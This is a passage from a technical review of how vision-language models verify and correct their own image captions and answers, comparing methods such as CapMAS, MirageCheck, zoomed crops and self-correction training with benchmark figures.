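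The models found 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the invented details and 30% to 68% of the omissions. They therefore accepted 12% to 50% of the invented details, well below the average false acceptance rate of 71% in VeriMap. People also had the most trouble with missing steps, finding 39% of the omissions, compared with 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to think of something that isn't in the text.

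The wording of the prompt strongly affected the detection of omissions but hardly affected the detection of contradictions and invented details. In a comparison of three prompts, a general question about errors found 31% of the omissions, and a prompt that listed the types of error found 79%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of the unaltered explanations. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions found 90% but raised false alarms on 50%. Balanced accuracy was therefore highest for the prompt that listed the types of error, at about 80%, compared with about 70% for the omissions prompt and 56% for the general question.

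Here, too, when the models missed something, they tended to miss it again when asked repeatedly. In five calls per explanation, they found only 42% of the omissions even once, although they found every contradiction all five times.

The contrast with VeriMap is suggestive, but the two tests differ in their images, models, prompts, tasks and kinds of error. Park and colleagues inserted errors by editing the text, so there was no particular reason for the checking model to share them. In VeriMap, the wrong answers were ones the model had already given from the same image.

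To measure a realistic false acceptance rate for a merge step, a developer has to collect false claims that the model wrote itself, such as a cat it reported where a flowerpot stands in poor light. Adding "a cat on the windowsill" to captions of photographs with plainly empty windowsills would probably give too low a rate, because the model would not have reported a cat there itself.

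## Making the same model's check more explicit

The medical tests in the previous section asked the model for a single verdict on a whole answer, which makes it easy for the model to repeat its first impression. Several methods keep the same model but ask it a narrower question, hide the proposed answer, or show it part of the image at higher resolution. A better question can bring out details already in the visual tokens, but the model needs a new view of the image to get details they lack.

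### One claim at a time

The simplest change is to split a caption into claims and test each one separately. CapMAS, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, works this way. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the pipeline has five stages:

1. A vision-language model writes five captions in response to five differently worded requests.
2. A language model merges the captions, working from the text alone.
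3. A language model splits the merged caption into claims.
4. The vision-language model receives the image and the words "True or False?" followed by a single claim.
5. A language model rewrites the merged caption without the claims that failed.

The fourth stage uses the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the model's first word, not just the word it picks. Each claim gets a hallucination score

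h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. The pipeline keeps a claim if h is below a threshold. For "There is a cat on the windowsill", probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give h = −log 0.9 ≈ 0.1, while 0.55 and 0.45 give h = −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3. A threshold of 1 would keep the claim in the first case and drop it in the second, although "True" is the likelier word both times. A developer can therefore make the check stricter without changing the model. But if the model confidently mistakes a flowerpot for a cat, the claim will pass at any reasonable threshold.

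Min and colleagues compared CapMAS with a plain request on the 400 images they used for ReflectCAP. The last column estimates how well the check separated true claims from false ones. It divides the odds that a claim is true after CapMAS by the odds before. If CapMAS only deletes claims from the plain caption, the result equals the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones.

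| Model | Precision, plain → CapMAS | Coverage, plain → CapMAS | Implied acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 → 84.2 | 68.1 → 67.7 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9 → 83.1 | 62.6 → 57.2 | 1.31 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1 → 72.2 | 54.9 → 53.3 | 1.45 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5 → 78.6 | 57.8 → 57.5 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3 → 72.0 | 57.9 → 57.4 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9 → 73.5 | 64.0 → 63.1 | 1.08 |
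| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3 → 79.3 | 69.2 → 68.8 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2 → 81.0 | 72.5 → 72.0 | 1.12 |

Precision rises for every model, by 3.6 points on average, and coverage falls for every model, by 1.3 points. ReflectCAP, by contrast, gains almost entirely in coverage. Min and colleagues also tried a broader check, in which the model looks at the image again and revises its whole caption. That lowered precision by an average of one point, so testing claims separately seems to help.

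However, the implied ratios are low, similar to the 1.05 to 1.29 from the medical questions. They are also rough, because the final rewrite can change more than it deletes. It is also unclear whether each captioner did its own checking in these runs, so a different model may be partly responsible for the results.

Jain and colleagues found a larger gain in precision for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.8% to 84.7%, with coverage unchanged at 60%. In a separate count in their paper, CapMAS captions had a precision of only 76.6%. The pipeline took 115 seconds per image, compared with 9 for a plain caption. They also warn that if the model tends to accept plausible falsehoods, the check will too.

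Their own method, SimLoss, achieves similar results without any check. During training, a separate image encoder converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the captioning model learns to produce an internal summary that matches the list for its photograph better than the lists for others in the batch. The training uses no captions, and the extra encoder isn't needed afterwards. The trained model reached a precision of 84.9% and a coverage of 59.9%, in under 6 seconds per image. Its captions averaged 115 words, compared with 190 for CapMAS. Several published examples break off mid-sentence, which suggests that an output limit kept them short. Since errors are more common in later sentences, that limit may explain part of the precision.

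Testing a claim on its own removes the influence of the surrounding caption. This can catch a fork that the model mentioned only because it had just written about plates. But the model sees the table no better than before, and the prompt still suggests the claim to it.

### Scoring objects without naming them

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, remove that suggestion too. They first measured how much the image influences each word of a caption by comparing the model's next-word probabilities with and without the image. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image's influence on object names dropped sharply after the first fifth of the text. Objects mentioned after that point were about ten times as likely to be hallucinated as those mentioned earlier.

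Their check therefore requires almost no text. The model receives the image and the instruction "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase". The program then looks up how probable each object from the caption would have been as the answer, without needing the answer itself. This gives "cat" a score even though the prompt never mentions a cat.

A randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 85% of the time. When the score is the word's probability in the original caption, the figure is only 69%. However, the direct yes-or-no questions in CLOSE reached 90% to 95% on the same kind of measure. The images and captions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that hiding the object's name improves the check.

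The score is also less suitable for detailed captions because it reflects how prominent an object is as well as whether it is there. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so a higher probability for one object leaves less for the others. When asked to name any element of a street scene, a model will probably output "car" or "building", and a real but tiny house number gets a very low score.

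Liu and colleagues' Self-Validation framework uses the scores in two ways. Best-of-N has the model write several captions and keeps the one whose objects have the highest average score. Filter-then-Aggregate deletes every sentence that contains a low-scoring object, then has the model merge the remaining sentences. A sentence that mentions a real bicycle and an invented cat is deleted whole. The check happens before the merge, and nothing checks the merged text.

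They tested both on 500 photographs of everyday scenes. The table shows the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinations and the F1 for objects, in per cent:

| Model | Hallucinated: plain / best of 10 / filter and merge 3 | F1: plain / best of 10 / filter and merge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.4 / 7.3 / 5.3 | 75.1 / 76.7 / 76.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13.0 / 6.6 / 5.1 | 77.0 / 77.2 / 76.7 |
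| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 18.9 / 9.4 / 4.2 | 71.6 / 74.5 / 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.9 / 4.1 / 3.1 | 74.4 / 72.7 / 70.6 |

Filtering and merging cut the hallucination rate by 61% to 78%. VCD and DeCo, two methods that adjust word probabilities while the model is writing, only brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate down to 14.9% and 12.9%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newest of the four models, F1 fell by 3.8 points even though the captions named far fewer wrong objects, so they must also have lost many real ones.

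These results are good evidence that a model can reject some of its own hallucinations once the preceding text is removed, but they cover only whole objects. A one-word answer can't express the claim that a chicken stands slightly higher than a goat's head. And when the model can't make out an object, the score is only a guess based on the rest of the scene.

### Stating expectations before seeing the answer

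Self-Grounded Verification is also meant to prevent the proposed answer from influencing the check, but it does so by having the model first write down what success should look like. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Let's Think in Two Steps* for judging software agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites and computers. The model first sees the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should involve. It then sees the agent's actions and screenshots, along with its description, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

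In one of their examples, an agent that has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searches for it and buys the first result. A plain check approves this, but a model that has already written down that the agent should compare prices rejects it, because nothing in the record shows that the first result was the cheapest. The benchmark's scoring script counts the purchase as a success, so some of the answers that the benchmark scores as right and the method rejects are arguably wrong.

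Across about 1,300 attempts and 14 model configurations, the extra step lowered false acceptance by 8 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Mini improved most. The share of failed attempts it accepted fell from 60% to 35%, while the share of successful ones it accepted fell only from 96% to 92%. For GPT-5, false acceptance fell from 22% to 13%. Balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 10.5 points in every configuration.

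Those gains come mostly from knowledge about how to do a task. The model had already learned that finding the cheapest product requires comparing prices, and the first step got it to apply this. But nobody can work out whether a photograph shows a cat on the windowsill without looking at it. Before it is given the claim, a caption checker could only describe the windowsill, which means processing the image again with the same encoder.

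Jin and colleagues tested that version on their medical questions. The model wrote down its visual findings, then received the proposed answer and judged it. Average false acceptance fell from 71.0% to 59.4%, and balanced accuracy rose from 55.2% to 57.3%. But for Phi-4-Multimodal, the strictest of the six models, false acceptance rose from 46% to 58%.

Andrade and colleagues likewise attribute many of the remaining failures in their tests to the models' weak integration of vision and language, and suggest adding specialised vision models.

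### MirageCheck

A list of findings may not include the detail that decides the question. Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck, which prompts the model for that detail directly. It runs only on answers that the model has already accepted in a plain check, so it can reject an accepted answer but can't restore a correct one that the plain check rejected.

For example, suppose the question is "What is on the windowsill?" and the model has accepted its own answer, "a cat".

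1. In a new conversation, the model sees the image and the question but not its earlier answer. This time it writes "a flowerpot", which becomes the rival answer.
2. In the Contrast stage, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as "What shape is the top edge of the dark object on the windowsill?"
3. In the Measure stage, another new conversation, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It writes "The top edge is straight and wider than the base."
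4. In the Bind stage, the model sees this observation and the two answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer came first. It picks the flowerpot, so the program withdraws the acceptance. If it had picked the cat, the acceptance would have stood.

The rival answer doesn't count as a vote. It only determines what to look for, and the observation then decides between the two answers.

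The table compares MirageCheck with other checks, using averages over six models and five question sets. "Answering afresh" means the model answers again without seeing the first answer, then compares the two. CausalLens and ClearSight increase the image's influence inside the model while it judges. The last column is calculated from the other two. All figures are percentages.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Right answers accepted |
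|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 72.9 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| Answering afresh | 89.6 | 52.6 | 94.8 |
| CausalLens | 64.0 | 55.0 | 74.1 |
| ClearSight | 63.2 | 54.9 | 72.9 |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 58.9 | 57.8 | 74.5 |
| MirageCheck | 39.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |

When the model checked answers by redoing each question from scratch, it accepted almost 90% of the wrong ones, mainly because it tended to repeat its mistake. Strengthening the influence of the image made the models reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and balanced accuracy did not improve. MirageCheck had a lower false acceptance rate than Self-Grounded Verification (39.5% versus 58.9%) and higher balanced accuracy (61.2% versus 57.8%).

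MirageCheck's balanced accuracy of 61% is still not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. It accepts two in five wrong answers and rejects almost two in five right ones. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. The results listed by model imply that false acceptance fell from 59.4% to 44.8% and that balanced accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 59.8%. On MedXpertQA, the collection with expert-level questions, balanced accuracy was slightly lower than with Self-Grounded Verification.

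In the earlier merge example, where a false claim was three times as bad as an omission, accepting additions was worthwhile only if the checker accepted true claims more than 1.5 times as often as false ones. MirageCheck's ratio is about 1.57 in the table above and about 1.44 in the results by model, so using the merge would be about as good as skipping it. Captions of everyday photographs may be easier to check than medical images, but Jin and colleagues did not test such captions.

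#### Which parts of the procedure matter

To find out whether MirageCheck needs all its stages, Jin and colleagues removed one at a time on a subset of the pathology questions:

| Version | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 53.0 | 69.5 | 58.3 |
| Without Contrast | 72.4 | 79.4 | 53.5 |
| Without Measure | 68.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
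| Without Bind | 68.8 | 59.6 | 45.4 |

Each removal eliminated most of the benefit. A good observation evidently helps little unless the model bases its verdict on it, since without Bind the procedure did worse than chance, accepting a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Hiding the answers during the Measure stage had a smaller effect. When the model could see both answers while it described the image, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). Telling the model during the Bind stage which answer was the original raised false acceptance by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

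MirageCheck needs about nine calls per answer, so a fair comparison must give other methods the same number. On a sample from two collections, MirageCheck accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted 76%. A third method, which had the model answer from scratch nine times and accepted when the answers agreed, accepted more than 99%. These figures cover only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which all three methods returned a verdict.

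A procedure that needs much less computation achieves part of the gain. After a plain acceptance, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and the program withdraws the acceptance if the two answers disagree. On one of the collections, this raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 58.2%, while MirageCheck reached 64.2%.

#### What MirageCheck can't see

MirageCheck depends on a disagreement between the original answer and the rival. As the previous section described, when the models answered afresh, they repeated most of their wrong answers or gave compatible ones. If the model sees a cat every time, it may never offer the flowerpot as a rival, and the description of the procedure leaves unclear what the Contrast stage should do then. The procedure is therefore best suited to errors that the model makes inconsistently.

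The Measure stage has a more basic limit because it uses the same encoder and view of the image as the first answer. If the visual tokens don't record the top edge of the dark shape, the model can only guess at it, however neutral the question. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their evidence. The decisive fact helped the models in their experiment with boxes and coordinates, but it came from human annotations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can obtain such a fact by itself.

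Checking a dozen new details in a caption at nine calls each would also take more than a hundred calls per image. A simpler version seems more practical. Self-Check Captioning, the audio method described earlier, already turns details into multiple-choice questions that the model answers without seeing its own caption. A caption merge could do the same, for example by giving the model the question "Is the goat's head higher than the chicken, lower, or level with it?" and comparing its answer with the claim.

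### Cropping and zooming

Cropping part of the image and sending it to the model again changes what the model can perceive. In the example from the first section, Gemma 3 reduces a 4,000 × 4,000 pixel photograph to 256 visual tokens, and the 1,000 × 1,000 pixel region around the window gets 16 of them. If a program crops that region from the original file and sends it as a separate image, the region gets all 256, and the model may then be able to see ears on the shape on the windowsill.

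A crop also removes the rest of the scene, which can help the model focus on the right region even if the crop adds no detail. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) proposes a way to separate this effect from that of added detail. In one condition, the language model receives only the region's tokens, saved from the first view. In the other, the encoder processes the crop as a new image. The saved tokens contain no new visual detail, so any advantage they have over the full view must come from removing the background.

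The clearest results come from clicking on screenshots. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi and colleagues had models click on a target in the full screenshot and then click again in a crop around the first point. In one example, the target is the option "List" in an Excel menu. Gemini 3.8 first clicks on "Time", but finds "List" in the enlarged crop. These are the results on 200 tasks:

| Model | Targets hit, one click | Targets hit, two-stage zoom | Change in misses |
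|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 | 64.5% | 87.5% | −65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0% | 87.0% | −41% |
| GPT-6.1 | 88.5% | 90.0% | Not significant |

On nearly the same tasks, a vote among three clicks on the full screenshot changed the number of misses by less than 5% in either direction. Zooming only when two clicks by the same model disagreed reduced misses by at most 13%, because a model that makes the same error twice never triggers the zoom. The gains came from the new view and were largest for the models that had missed the most targets.

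For Sonnet 5.5, the benefit depended on the extra detail in the crop. Shrinking the crops lowered its hit rate by 9 points, and enlarging them beyond their original resolution didn't help. Neither change had a significant effect on Gemini 3.8. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) cites earlier work in which enlarging or padding an image, without changing its content, made open models less accurate, and small changes in size turned right answers into wrong ones.

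#### Checking a report against crops

Shi and colleagues also used crops to check whole lists of objects, which is closer to checking a caption. A model listed the objects in a full image and then, in separate calls, the objects in four crops. The program deleted an object from the first list if it lay entirely inside a crop but was missing from that crop's list. They tried this with three models on screenshots and on photographs of shop shelves.

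The check reduced total errors by 20% to 46% in four of the six combinations. In those four, it also left 12% to 23% fewer errors than a check against a second list from the full image. This is direct evidence that the same model is a better checker when it has a new view. In the other two, total errors rose by 13% for Sonnet 5.5 on screenshots and by 38% for Gemini 3.8 on shelves.

Four combinations succeeded because only 3% to 24% of the entries the program deleted matched real objects. In the other two, the model had overlooked real objects in the crops, so 62% and 76% of the deleted entries matched real objects. Like any other check, a zoomed check needs to be tested on labelled images before it deletes anything.

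#### When a crop loses information

Cropping can also cut an object in half. Shi and colleagues split photographs of many similar objects into four slightly overlapping crops, doubled the size of the crops and had models list the objects in each. Sonnet 5.5's counting error fell by 70% on the one-third of images with the smallest objects. GPT-6.1's counting error rose by 78% on the one-third with the largest, where many objects were wider than the overlap, so no single crop contained them whole. On screenshots, models were 16 to 42 percentage points less likely to list an object if a crop boundary cut through it.

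In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi and colleagues derive from this that splitting an image can't lower the expected share of objects found if no crop shows the objects with fewer visual tokens than the full image did and neighbouring crops overlap by at least the size of one object. Neither condition is enough by itself.

The rule covers finding objects, but a caption also describes how they relate to each other. To check whether the chicken stands higher than the goat's head, the model needs both animals in one crop, which may take up most of the photograph and leave little room to zoom in. Separate crops would show each animal in more detail but lose their relative height, unless the program records where each crop came from.

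Someone or something also has to choose the region. In the clicking tests, the model's first click determined the crop, so a first click far from the target could produce a crop that left the target out. To check a caption that mentions a cat on a windowsill, the model would have to find the windowsill before it could look more closely. Finding the windowsill is usually easier than identifying what is on it, so this caption is a good candidate for a zoomed check.

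A crop can't add detail that the original file lacks. If the camera recorded the shape as a dark smudge, or the application stored only a small copy of the photograph, the enlarged region will show a larger smudge. In the small medical test described earlier, cropping didn't clearly help even with regions that people had marked.

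## Repeated self-correction and training for better perception

The checks described so far withdraw or delete whatever fails. Other systems send the verdict back to the model, have it write a new answer, and then check the new answer. This gives the model more chances to fix an error, but it also gives a mistaken verdict more influence, because the next answer builds on it.

### One round of revision, then five

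Min and colleagues tested the simplest version on captions. The model writes a plain caption, looks at the image again and revises the text. The table shows how the revision changed each score, in percentage points:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
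| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.5 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −1.7 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 |

Precision rose for only two of the eight models, so most of the small gains in F1 came from added detail. Two of the three smallest open models got worse on both measures.

Jin and colleagues ran five rounds on their medical questions. In each round, the model judged its current answer in a fresh conversation. The prompt for the next answer then contained the verdict and the explanation, and asked the model to look at the image again and provide a corrected answer. They compared plain verdicts with MirageCheck, using 6,000 runs for each:

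| Measure | Plain verdicts | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the first round | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy after five rounds | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Initially wrong runs with at least one false acceptance | 87.7% | 42.7% |

A false acceptance makes an error hard to correct because the model's next input includes a statement that the answer was correct and an argument for it. With plain verdicts, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers were corrected, depending on the question set. Most false acceptances happened in the first round, and later rounds added 9 to 15 percentage points.

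A merge step could lock in errors the same way. Suppose a developer runs ReflectCAP's merge twice, using the first merged caption as the base caption for the second. If the first merge mistakenly accepted a mention of a cat on the windowsill, that mention becomes trusted text in the second, and the rules keep it even if a draft mentions a flowerpot instead.

Lock-in explains why wrong answers stay wrong, but accuracy can fall only if the model also abandons right answers. The figures above imply that it abandoned roughly 8% to 15% of them. False rejections are a likely cause. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had rejected about 30% of its right answers in the single-verdict tests, lost 17.2 points of accuracy in a separate five-round test on two of the collections. HuatuoGPT-Vision, which had rejected less than 3%, changed by only 0.3 points.

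MirageCheck prevented the overall decline but produced almost no gain, because when it rejects an answer, the model still has to find the right one in the same visual tokens. When the model answered afresh in the earlier tests, it corrected only 8% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 59 are wrong at the start. At its average rates in the main tests, MirageCheck would reject about 36 of these, and the model would correct about three. MirageCheck would also reject about 16 of the 41 right answers, and if the model changed three of those to wrong answers, there would be no net gain.

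Plain verdicts did more damage even though MirageCheck rejects right answers more often. The reason is less clear, but a plain verifier that wrongly rejects an answer may also write a misleading explanation, which the model then reads.

There is also reason for some caution about the 42.7%. In every collection, fewer than 3% of Phi-4-Multimodal's initially wrong runs had a false acceptance, but a single pass of MirageCheck accepted 38% of that model's wrong answers in the main tests. Five rounds can't produce fewer false acceptances than the first round alone, so the loop probably used a stricter version of the check or a very different sample. For MedGemma, MirageCheck increased false acceptance in three of the five collections.

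### Learning when to revise

If a model's verdicts are poor, a developer can train it to give better ones. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much accuracy depends on the wording of the check. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changing only the checking prompt moved final accuracy on general photo questions from 47.2% to 52.4%, and the best wording for photographs was not the best for tables. Having the model write its own checking questions didn't solve this, as accuracy fell from 51.7% with one such question to 50.2% with three.

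Their system, MOTIVE, therefore uses five checking prompts and averages the probabilities of "yes". If the average is at least 0.5, the program returns the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, up to three answers in total. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.55, 0.55, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.38, so the model would try again even though three of the five prompts favour acceptance. Averaging gave slightly better final answers than a majority vote.

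During training, a program compares each answer with the reference answer. The model learns to assign high probabilities to right answers and low probabilities to wrong ones, both for each prompt and on average.

Zhu and colleagues also derive how much averaging can help. If each prompt gives a score that is right on average but has random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of at most ρ, then the average of K scores has

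expected squared error ≤ σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five prompts, the limit is 0.36σ² for a correlation of 0.2 and 0.84σ² for a correlation of 0.8. More prompts can't bring it below ρσ². The formula also assumes that the scores have no shared bias. If the model mistakes a flowerpot for a cat, all five scores will be too high, and averaging them won't remove the bias.

With MOTIVE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made the correct decision to accept an answer or try again 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% with an ordinary prompted check, averaged over five sets of questions. Final accuracy was 55.1% without a check, 57.5% with the ordinary check and 63.1% with MOTIVE. Two other small models improved by similar amounts.

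The share of correct decisions is ordinary accuracy, so it can be high simply because most answers are right. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, MOTIVE's decisions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B were correct 90.1% of the time. But 90.7% of the final answers were right, so accepting every answer might have scored about the same.

These results show better decisions about when to revise, but they don't show whether perception improved. The training also rewards right answers directly, and it changes the same model that reads the image. A version trained only on answers could have separated the two effects, but its reported scores are identical to the untrained model's in every cell of the table, so the effect of answer training alone remains unknown.

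In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise its reasoning as well as check it. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 worked examples in which GPT-4o checks its own steps and corrects the wrong ones. They then had the model write several solutions to each new question and trained it to prefer the ones that a stronger model ranked highest.

| Measure | Untrained | After the examples | After preference training |
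|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 39.9% | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Errors that the model detects | 48.2% | 61.9% | 69.2% |
| Wrong answers changed to right | 10.2% | 16.8% | 23.1% |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 1.2% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

The first two rows imply that the untrained model accepted fewer than 40% of its right answers and had a balanced accuracy below 44%. After training, it accepted about 69% of right answers and rejected about 69% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy rose to about 69%.

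Most of the training data is mathematical, though, and a model can often fix a mathematical error by recalculating. Qian and colleagues don't separate these fixes from corrected misreadings. They report that the model tended to confirm its answers when it checked them by solving the problem again. When it assumed that the answer was wrong and looked for a contradiction, its verdicts were more balanced but less accurate overall. That strategy is of little use for checking a caption, because a bicycle being blue wouldn't contradict anything else in the scene.

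### Training a model to correct captions

*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) trains a model to correct its own captions. The model writes a caption, is told to correct it and writes a second version. A program then splits both versions and a human-checked reference caption into objects, attributes and relations. The model earns a reward for adding items that are in the reference or removing items that aren't, and a penalty for adding wrong objects and attributes or removing correct ones.

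Suppose the first caption of the house mentions a dog and a cat, and the reference mentions a dog and an open window. Replacing the cat with the window earns two rewards, while deleting the dog incurs a penalty. The reward can also penalise a true detail that the reference omits, but Zhang and colleagues found this uncommon with thorough references.

They first fine-tuned the models on 6,500 captions that people had corrected and completed, then trained the correction step. The table gives the scores for objects with Qwen2-VL-7B, in per cent:

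| Version | Precision, first → corrected caption | Coverage, first → corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7 → 83.6 | 56.8 → 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the human-corrected captions | 80.0 → 80.5 | 62.7 → 62.2 |
| Also trained to correct | 80.5 → 80.2 | 64.5 → 66.0 |

Before the last stage of training, asking the model to correct itself made almost no difference. After that stage, self-correction raised coverage by 1.5 points and lowered precision slightly. So the model mainly learned to add objects it had left out, with no sign that it got better at removing hallucinations. The penalties still mattered, because without them coverage reached 67.6% but precision fell to 77.5%.

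This resembles a trained version of ReflectCAP's detail caption and merge. Most of the added objects were correct, so they must have been visible to the model in some form. Better use of available information could explain the whole gain.

### Rewarding a useful description

A developer can also reward the model for what it reports from the image. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang and colleagues train a vision-language model that alternates between passages recording what it sees and passages reasoning about it. Their blindfolded reasoner, the text-only model, then answers from the recorded observations alone. If it answers correctly, the observations earn a reward, even if the vision-language model's own answer is wrong.

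Ordinary training on final answers would discourage every word of a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on the observations if they were enough to answer the question, and strengthen it if they weren't. In the earlier menu example, a model that reads both prices correctly but adds them wrongly should keep reading prices the same way and change how it adds.

They tested the effect by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the perception part of the reward. V\*, HRBench and InfoVQA depend on fine visual detail, while MathVista tests visual mathematics:

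| Version | V\* | HRBench | InfoVQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.4% | 69.2% | 80.7% | 68.2% |
| Trained on final answers only | 79.7% | 70.1% | 82.3% | 74.4% |
| Full method | 86.6% | 74.2% | 87.0% | 73.8% |

The last row is 4 to 7 points higher than the one above it on the three detail tests and slightly lower on mathematics. This is good evidence that the added reward improved what the model gets from an image, not just its reasoning. The model answers without an outside checker, so the difference can't come from better accept-or-reject decisions.

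The reward is also fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues had three people judge whether 979 sets of observations were sufficient to reach the right answer. The text-only model passed 13% of the insufficient sets and failed 14% of the sufficient ones, so it was far more reliable than the self-verifiers in the medical tests. However, it relies on the reference answer, so it works only during training.

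For captions, the main weakness is that observations can be sufficient to answer the question and still contain false details. If the question is about the house number, a description that gives the right number earns the full reward even if it also includes a nonexistent cat on the windowsill. Training for accurate captions would need many questions per image, including some about objects that aren't there.

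### Practising on misread images

*From Seeing to Thinking* describes a way to find images that a model misreads. A language model turns detailed human captions into questions, and the vision-language model answers each one twice, once from the image and once from the caption. The training set includes only the questions that the vision-language model gets wrong from the image and right from the caption. In these cases, the model understands the question and can use the information, but fails to get it from the image.

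The training starts with these questions, continues with text-only mathematics and ends with visual reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reversing the order lowered the average score on visual mathematics from 42.3% to 37.7%. Training on reasoning alone raised the mathematics score but lowered the score on MMStar, a broader visual test, by 1.6 points.

The perception questions are more useful for training than the captions they come from. Replacing them with fine-tuning on captions lowered accuracy on WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, by 8.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that human captions can teach a model to state details it can't see. Training on the questions partly protects against this, because the model writes five answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a plaque is a blur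 and all five answers give the wrong year, none scores above the average and the model learns almost nothing from that image.

The gains in perception are modest. These are the scores before and after the full training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 67.5% → 70.5% | 70.9% → 74.5% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 86.7% → 86.8% | 88.1% → 87.9% |
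| Average of four perception tests | 76.3% → 77.2% | 79.2% → 80.4% |

The flat POPE scores suggest that the training did little to stop the models from hallucinating objects, the error that matters most when checking captions.

This training updates the vision encoder, so it can change the visual tokens, which a second call cannot do. An encoder that learns to preserve the top edge of a dark shape gives both the writer and the checker more visual information. However, the experiments don't isolate this effect. Training in stages scored 1.5 points higher on visual mathematics than training on all the data mixed together, but the mixed version kept its encoder frozen, so updating the encoder may account for part of the difference.

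### Learning only from captions that pass an outside check

A model can also learn from its own descriptions if something filters out the bad ones. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) has a model write a caption, its reasoning and an answer for each training question. Two outside programs then check the caption. One measures how well it matches the image, and the other compares it with the text that optical character recognition (OCR) finds in the image. As text covers more of the image, the text check becomes stricter and the image check looser.

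What happens next depends on which parts are correct:

- If the caption passes and the answer is right, the model trains on the whole response.
- If the caption passes but the answer is wrong, the model reasons again with the caption in its prompt. The new response enters training only if its answer is right.
- If the caption fails, the program leaves the example out of that round.

In the first stage of training, filtering by captions as well as answers raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 49.8% to 60.7% on a set of language questions and from 62.4% to 69.5% on everyday scenes. The second stage, which adds the repaired examples, raised these scores to 64.9% and 72.7%. With the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, the full method beat the best alternative by only about 2 points on each of four subjects.

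These scores are for answers, so they are indirect evidence about the captions. The filter is also coarse, because it gives a caption of several sentences one score for the image and one for the text. A caption that places the chicken slightly too high but describes the rest of the farmyard correctly would almost certainly pass.

The filter also gives the model the least practice on the images it perceives worst. Some of those images may enter training later, because the model writes new captions in every round. But the model learns nothing from an image if it never produces an acceptable caption for it.

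### Knowing when a detail is unclear

A model will still be unable to perceive some details after any training, but it can learn how confident to be about them. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true.

One part of MOTIVE's training encourages this by penalising the squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take the dark shapes from earlier, which all look the same to the model and of which 30% are cats. If the model gives "cat" a score of s every time, the average penalty is

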